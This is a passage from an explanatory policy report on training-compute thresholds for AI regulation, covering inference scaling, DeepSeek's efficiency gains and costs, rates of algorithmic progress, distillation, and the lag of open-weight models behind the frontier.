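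All this concerns only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. A regulator who looked only at the final run would have concluded that OpenAI was using less compute, even though its projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled that year.

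GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader slowdown in the growth of training compute among leading models. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would have produced a 56-fold increase over the same period. Some developers trained much larger models, but these weren't reliably the best ones. A projection of the largest training run could therefore remain accurate while becoming less useful to policymakers for identifying the most capable model.

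Epoch AI expected OpenAI's reversal to be brief. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up with pre-training in eight months. Tripling it at the start adds 2% to total training compute, but tripling it once the two are equal doubles the total. Such rapid growth must slow when developers run short of chips, and after that they have to increase total training compute to make further gains. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last little more than another year, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It said that shortages of good text or of suitable reinforcement learning tasks might prove it wrong.

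### GPT-6 and the return of large pre-training runs

The forecast appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark saying that the company had never before pre-trained on that many GPUs at the site. Some of the growth was therefore in pre-training rather than reinforcement learning.

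Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much larger the run was. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. A 100-day run on 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, at 40% of peak speed, would use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within the range for GPT-4.5. Chips two and a half times as fast would bring the total to about 9 × 10²⁶. So the chip count alone can't confirm the forecast, and the conclusion depends on OpenAI's description of the run as its largest. The chip count also can't settle Josh You's 2025 guess that nobody would do a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

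Astra is evidence against the idea that pre-training had stopped producing gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have used that many chips if it had a cheaper way to get the same result. Astra doesn't show that gains per unit of compute are as large as they were before 2024, because OpenAI changed the other factors at the same time.

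The trend is less clear for the industry as a whole. In mid-2026, a summary by Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely above Grok-3 from February 2025. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI still reported in November 2026, the record would have reached more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Either the largest runs stopped growing for about a year, or developers did larger ones and did not disclose them. A growth rate fitted to six years of data would change little in either case, so the steady rate is only weak evidence against a break in the trend.

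### Ord's two arguments against compute thresholds

Ord's essay for Forethought appeared in February 2025, when the EU's threshold was law but its duties for large models did not yet apply. He argued that inference could undermine training compute thresholds, both when used in deployment and when used during training.

The deployment argument starts from an exchange rate. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb:

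$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}$$

Increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, should therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Regulators would have had no reason to examine this model, because its training compute was below the threshold.

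Running a model that way for everyone would be ruinous, but a person with one dangerous question needs only one answer. In the appendix to the Forethought essay, Ord approximates the compute a model uses over its lifetime as

$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the weights the model learns), *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of questions people ask and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. With rough values for a GPT-4-level model, 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens an answer, deployment overtakes pre-training only after ten billion questions. Someone asking a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the cost came anywhere near that of training it.

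The same arithmetic also limits the damage from a sudden jump in capability. A company that needs 100 times more inference per task can run only a hundredth as many copies on its chips, so the jump would reach fewer users at first. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026.

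Ord saw a problem in principle with including inference in a compute threshold. A training threshold separates models that might be dangerous from those that aren't before anyone uses them. Deployment compute is a property of each use, so a rule based on it would have to track what users do.

Ord's argument about training is more speculative. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a new version to produce the same answers without the reasoning, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used it for AlphaGo Zero, which combined a network that could choose Go moves without looking ahead with a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times to find better ones. After each batch of 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had found, which made the next search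 stronger. Within three days the system won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was rated 5,185 with search. The network alone was rated 3,055, about as good as a professional, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

Most of what people want from language models can't be checked as perfectly as a game of Go, which always has a winner. Ord writes that the process could also fail because it levels off early or needs a larger model at each round. The revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds that nobody had yet seen a company make it work for language models. If a company did, its training compute would still add up, and Ord expects the total to cross the threshold in the EU's rules. He worries that the company could make a lot of progress in private first, because the EU's duties depend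 on it placing a model on the European market.

Ord also softened the deployment argument between February and October 2025. In the essay, Ord warned that inference scaling "threatens to break" the whole approach of training thresholds. In the later paper, Ord wrote that it complicates the approach and didn't recommend abandoning it, reasoning that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, because they also benefit from extra inference.

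### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord's rule of thumb drew partly on work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who in 2023 studied five ways of trading between training compute and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their conclusion that each technique can reduce one kind of compute by around one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one order. Combining techniques might save two or three orders, but usually no more, because many of them work in similar ways. Epoch AI has since said that the trade is possible only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

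Ord's example, which replaces three orders of magnitude of training compute, is therefore at the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible in general. They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts carry no penalty. For these, they thought a developer could use a million times more inference compute and 1,000 times less training compute. They expected few such tasks to matter economically, but one of their examples was hacking, which is among the things regulators worry about most.

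All this predated reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the trade-off between training and inference compute on newer models. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates strict compute limits. The study combined public benchmark runs with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the runs by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

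To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14.4, or 1.16 orders. The corrected figure is still consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson, but it makes inference a slightly better substitute for training, which makes training-compute thresholds slightly less effective. Ord's factor of 0.7 means that about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference can replace one order of magnitude of training, so 10,000 times more inference is equivalent to about 630 times more training. At 1.16 orders, it would be equivalent to about 2,800 times more training, if the same ratio held over that range.

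Counting tokens may also overstate how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so each token takes less compute to produce. If developers had scaled model size and training text in equal proportion, the smaller model would have about a third as many parameters, and generating 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times as much compute. Real models depart considerably from that pattern. The estimates of training compute are also uncertain, and the models in each group differ in age and design as well as size. The 14-fold figure comes from one score on one benchmark, and even its first digit is unreliable.

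Ruiloba Portilla's broader findings are more reliable. For models from every release period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Part of the levelling off could be due to the tests, since no model can score above 100%. The number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time on most benchmarks, so developers seem to be raising this limit.

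A comparison of two open-weight OpenAI models controls for more factors. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model was trained with about nine times more compute. It scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times more from each increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer conversations, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks, which suggests that extra inference is a poor replacement for training on the tasks where a regulator would most like to rule out such a replacement. Two models are a small sample, and each estimate of the gain from extra tokens comes from only two settings.

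These results weaken Ord's deployment argument, though less than Ruiloba Portilla concludes. Because larger models always do better, compute still helps to identify the frontier, which supports a threshold that moves with it. A fixed threshold, however, is meant to catch every model that could do a certain amount of harm. If a 10²⁴ model with enough inference can already do that harm, it doesn't matter for this purpose that a 10²⁷ model would do better. The study also leaves to further work repeated attempts with a checker, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson allowed the largest savings.

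The study offers circumstantial evidence for Ord's argument about training. Developers increasingly train small models on far more text than would minimise training compute, which makes the models cheap to run. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheap inference makes it cheaper to produce reasoning for the next model to learn from. Public data can't show whether any company is running the full loop.

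### Revised thresholds in Europe, California and New York

By 2025 legislators knew about reasoning models, and the simplest response was to count post-training compute. Early that year, Caputo doubted whether the EU AI Act's phrase "cumulative" compute could cover reasoning models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission settled most of this by telling providers to add up all compute meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. That includes reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, but not the compute people use once the model is on the market.

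California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold of Biden's revoked order. The computing counted toward the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU's rules, the law does not mention synthetic data in its definition of what counts. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

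New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That version referred to the operations used to train a model and did not mention post-training. It also covered any model distilled from a covered one, meaning a small model trained to imitate a large one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

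Including post-training in the total closes an obvious loophole but does little to address the change that o1 brought. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Adding 10% for reasoning training gives about 4.2 × 10²⁵, which is still above the EU threshold and below the American ones, although the model's score on GPQA Diamond had risen by 29 points. A FLOP of reinforcement learning counts the same as a FLOP of pre-training, even when it improves the model more. Counting reasoning training will matter more as its share of the total grows.

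The EU's treatment of companies that modify another company's model has a similar weakness. Under the guidelines, a company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The reinforcement learning that raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 10% to 71% used about a fifth of its base model's training compute. Another company could make a comparable improvement to an existing model and stay below the threshold.

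Some compute remains hard to count under any of these rules. Epoch AI and its coauthors point to reward models (which grade attempts during reinforcement learning) and to the large models used to train smaller ones through distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Tools such as web search can also improve a finished model considerably without further training.

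Some proposed thresholds treat reasoning separately. Ord suggests covering models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, as well as those with more than perhaps 10²⁴ that have had the post-training needed to use long inference. MIRI's proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. Both would cover models that a single threshold for total training compute misses, but regulators would have to distinguish pre-training from post-training, and developers increasingly mix the two.

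The EU can adapt most easily. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. As Ord notes, under the code of practice that accompanies the act, developers should take inference compute into account when they assess a model. This partly makes up for leaving inference compute out of the total.

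California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Ord points out that the law currently gives regulators no way to switch to a test of capabilities. New York's threshold is also written into the statute, so changing it would require an amendment.

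## December 2024 to 2026: DeepSeek and the falling cost of a given capability

Compute thresholds rest on the idea that a very capable model takes a lot of compute to train. In late December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, which scored about as well as GPT-4o on many benchmarks. V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o and well below the EU threshold. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on AIME in the company's tests, against 79.2% for o1. Both DeepSeek models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

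### How V3 saved computing

Most of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, the experts, and one more that handles every token. A router scores the 256 for each token and picks the best eight:

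$$h = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 8}} g_i\,E_i(u)$$

Here *u* is the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the layer, and *h* is the result. *Eᵢ(u)* is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ* is that expert's score divided by the sum of the eight chosen experts' scores. The layer does not run the other 248 experts on this token.

Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which eight experts the router picks. After each training step, the bonus falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

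How much this saved depends on which model V3 is compared with. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. At those rates, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of text would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama, which fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The DeepSeek researchers call the saving an order of magnitude. But Alibaba's dense Qwen-2.5 72B needs 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3.

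DeepSeek also cut the memory that the model needs while it writes. For each token so far, a language model normally stores lists of numbers, called "keys" and "values", that let later tokens refer back to it. V3 stores one much shorter list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. DeepSeek runs the model on Nvidia H800 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The saving matters most at inference, but it also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model has to write many long attempts.

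The third saving came from lower-precision arithmetic. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but V3 did most of its multiplication with 8-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so the software rescales numbers to fit, and a single very large value can push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled numbers in small groups so that an outlier affected only its own group. The H800 also rounds too coarsely when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products. This caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

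Spreading experts over many chips adds communication time, because each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts. V3's chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule that let them do both at once.

### Reinforcement learning without a value model

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model on problems with checkable answers. The usual algorithm for this, PPO, also trains a second network, the value model, to predict how good an answer will be from only part of it. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. Long reasoning also makes the prediction harder, because the model being trained may later discard what it has just written.

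*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training method that drops the value model. Like the basic formula for training reasoning models, it compares each attempt's mark with the average for its group, here 16 attempts. DeepSeek then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's marks. If 8 of the 16 attempts are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1 instead of +0.5. If only 2 are right, each gets +2.65 instead of +0.875, so rare successes on hard problems count for even more.

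DeepSeek tested PPO and the new method on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so the new method's advantages were mostly lower cost and greater convenience.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek published V3's costs when it released the model, but it published R1's costs only later, in a revised version of the R1 paper. It calculated both by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

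| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, the first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The training cost comes to $5.576 million for V3 and another $294,000 for R1. The V3 figure is believable because doing 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported chip-hours requires each chip to run at only about 390 trillion operations a second. That is around 40% of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and 20% with 8-bit ones. Outsiders can check the model's size from its weights, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

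DeepSeek states that the table's figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, and R1's excludes pilot runs on a smaller model. The table also omits salaries, and it counts the chips at a rental price, although DeepSeek or its backers had to buy them. Press reports said the company had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. At $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the headline figure "misleading" because of such omissions. But DeepSeek had listed the research exclusions beside the figure, which became misleading when people compared it with other companies' whole budgets.

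R1's GPU-hours also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero, about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, was too high. The reinforcement learning took under 4% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training, and its share in FLOP was probably lower still, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when generating text than in pre-training. This puts it even further below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models than Epoch AI's estimate did.

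### January 2025

DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's App Store in the last week of January and shook American markets, as NBC DFW reported. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Investors presumably feared that if good models needed so few chips, companies would buy fewer of them. People in Washington argued about export controls, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite American limits on the chips it could buy.

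*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated an early claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. If that was right, forecasts based on training compute had a serious flaw. Kumar and Manning had forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but their count would leave out V3 even though it was near the frontier, so a regulator relying on such forecasts would have been watching the wrong developers.

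The main reply came from a competitor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". His case, which Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, sets out in a few lines, amounts to this formula:

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{\text{cost of the older model}}{q \times a^{t}}$$

Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 4 each year, and he took V3 to be one year newer than the American models he compared it with. He put the saving from settling for V3's lower quality at another factor of 2, which he called generous to V3. On those numbers, a model like V3 should cost an eighth as much as the American models. He disclosed only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

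Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. If the older model cost that much, V3 was on the trend. If it cost more, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts, and if it cost less, V3 was more expensive. A one-year gap between the models may be too long, though, because Amodei also wrote that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. The table gives the break-even cost of the older model for both gaps, with and without the allowance for quality.

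| Time between models | V3 worse by a factor of 2 | V3 equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $45 million | $22 million |
| 8.5 months | $30 million | $15 million |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost between half and 1.5 times what the trend predicted. Either would be an unremarkable deviation. For the cost ratio to be 50 to 1, the older model would have had to cost about $280 million. Amodei's main point therefore still holds when his assumptions are changed, provided that his description of Sonnet's cost is accurate. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that description, and he had an obvious interest in playing down a rival.

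The value of *q* is also doubtful. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 39% on the AIME mathematics competition to Sonnet's 16%, but solved 42% of real software problems to Sonnet's 51%. Amodei acknowledged that a single scaling curve is a crude average.

V3 looks more surprising next to models whose developers published the details. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3, needed about ten times as many operations per token, and did worse on most tests. If efficiency improves by a factor of 4 a year, five months should bring an improvement of less than a factor of 2. An analyst with only public information would therefore have seen a sudden jump. If Amodei is right, the leading American companies had already made similar gains in private, and the jump was in what outsiders knew. Anyone setting a baseline from public data would find it hard to distinguish that from a jump in efficiency itself.

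Dario Amodei considered DeepSeek's R1 much less interesting than V3, and essentially a replication of o1. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls* thought he had underrated R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without human-written solutions to imitate. DeepSeek had also explained how, so other companies could copy the method at little cost.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

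Amodei's factor of 4 was a guess, but researchers had tried to measure something similar. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and fitted a scaling law with a clock in it:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-r_N (Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-r_D (Y-Y_0)}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *Y* the year. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The two exponential terms shrink the loss each year, as a larger model and more training text would. The researchers calculated from the fitted rates, *r*, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress than better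 algorithms did.

If chips also deliver 40% more computing per dollar each year, the combined factor is 3.8, close to Amodei's guess. But DeepSeek trained V3 on a generation of chips that American companies already had, so the hardware gain may not belong in his comparison.

In the equation, efficiency depends only on the date, so an improvement helps a tiny model as much as a huge one. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time. These fitted nearly as well, so they couldn't tell from their data whether the benefit depends on model size.

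In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10. In contrast, the earlier study's rate implied a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023.

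Scale accounts for much of the difference. When the researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. This is what happens when two methods have different scaling exponents. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as *C*^(−*γ*₁) with the old method and as *C*^(−*γ*₂) with the new one. The new method then matches the old one with *f* times less compute, where

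$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\gamma_1/\gamma_2}$$

If the exponents are equal, *f* is constant. If the new method's loss falls faster, *f* rises with the training budget, so measured efficiency improves every year that budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything.

Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total on a log scale. The full gain equals a factor of 2.1 a year over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a critique by Whitfill, who thinks biases in the historical data may have inflated the earlier estimate about tenfold. Correcting for that would give nearly the same annual rate.

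The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers took their value for mixture of experts, a factor of 2, from other studies. Putting a yearly rate of 2.1 into Amodei's formula, with a gap of 8.5 months and a *q* of 2, lowers the break-even cost to $19 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would then be about 1.6 times cheaper than the trend. Still, if two inventions produced most of a decade's progress, the yearly rate is an average over a few large steps and is of little use for predicting progress over eight months.

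For policy baselines, the finding about scale matters more than the exact rate. Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency, as if the two were independent. If larger training runs produce part of the efficiency gain, a policy that slows the growth of compute will also slow efficiency gains. A baseline that assumes a fixed efficiency trend would then understate the policy's effect.

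DeepSeek's newer models provide a rough check for 2026. Training compute, estimated as six operations per active parameter per training token, was about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Flash and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash's base model outperforms that of V3.2, an update of V3, on most benchmarks. The compute needed to match V3 therefore fell by a factor of at least 1.3 in about a year and a half, whereas halving every 8 months would have reduced it by a factor of more than 4. The actual reduction may be larger than 1.3 because V4-Flash also performed better than V3.

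### Matching an old model and advancing the frontier

All these rates describe the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which can fall without developers spending less. In Amodei's illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of some set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An improvement that halves the cost brings the first model down to $5 million, but it also makes the $100 million model better. Companies want the better model, so he expected them to put all their savings into larger training runs.

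DeepSeek did so itself. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3's. On very long texts, it needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and a tenth of the attention memory. DeepSeek presents these savings as a way to let models reason for longer. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported another fall in the cost of running a model and announced further scaling in the same paragraph.

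The figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4 is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but it omits attention calculations and post-training, both of which the European Commission's guidelines count. In post-training, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, before combining them into one. With the omitted computation included, V4's total could easily exceed the threshold, whereas DeepSeek's efficiency had kept V3 below it.

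Falling compute requirements undermine a fixed threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, a capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP will require 10²⁵ after 28 months. At a factor of 2.1, the same drop takes 37 months.

### Distillation as a rival explanation

Catching up may also be cheap because the followers distil the leaders' models. A company distilling its own model can train the "student" model on the probabilities that the "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. An outsider can usually collect only the teacher's text, but that can be enough.

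DeepSeek used little compute to make existing models from Alibaba and Meta much better at reasoning. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions, and trained the models on them two or three times over. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so training the largest of these models, with 70 billion parameters, took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at most, less than 0.2% of V3's training compute.

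How much V3 and R1 owed to American models is harder to establish, and Amodei took no position on it. *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3's pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but denies that DeepSeek deliberately included such text in the final phase of pre-training. Distillation could have made V3 better for its cost, but it can't explain the low number of operations per token, which follows from V3's public design. R1 also couldn't have copied o1's reasoning directly, because o1 showed users only its final answers.

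By 2026 distillation had become a dispute between governments. In talks that July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason China was closing the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

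The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique, and DeepSeek used it to merge V4's specialists into one model. But the accusation concerns distilling other companies' models, and any baseline depends on how far it is true. If the followers depend on distillation, restricting access to American models would slow them, and an American pause would leave them with nothing stronger to copy. If they depend mainly on their own efficiency gains, both policies would slow them much less. A steady lag of a few months is consistent with either explanation.

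### The lag in late 2026

Analysts measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and looking up when a proprietary model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so the lag of Chinese open-weight models doesn't hold for American ones.

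Other measures give longer lags. DeepSeek places V4-Pro 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculates 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, more than six months behind.

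| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Reasoning benchmarks (*DeepSeek-V4*) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Mozilla) | average | 4 months |
| METR time horizons (Mozilla) | fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

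All of these comparisons use released models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic commercially successful. They warn against using one set of tests to measure the gap over several years, since each benchmark suits the models of its own period. A fall in the lag from 130 days to 64 on an index could therefore understate how much the gap has narrowed in practice.

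Extrapolating the lag between open and closed models has already given one wrong date. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to the gap on Artificial Analysis's main index, which had been shrinking since 2024. The line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin (2026) used that date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, but doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's figure for the lag on a related index was 93 days. Extrapolating Mozilla's figures could mislead in the same way. In its data, time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap in about 11 months if both rates held.

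The lag limits what the leading companies can achieve by promising to withhold a capability. If they withhold a hacking capability for a year and an open-weight model offers it after seven months, the last five months of restraint do little to keep it from anyone willing to download that model.

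## October 2022 to December 2026: export controls and forecasts of Chinese computing power

How far Chinese models lag depends partly on how many chips their developers can get. Since October 2022 the United States has limited that supply through export controls issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. BIS has since tightened, suspended, loosened and rewritten the controls, so forecasting Chinese computing power also requires forecasting American policy.

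### From the A100 to the H20

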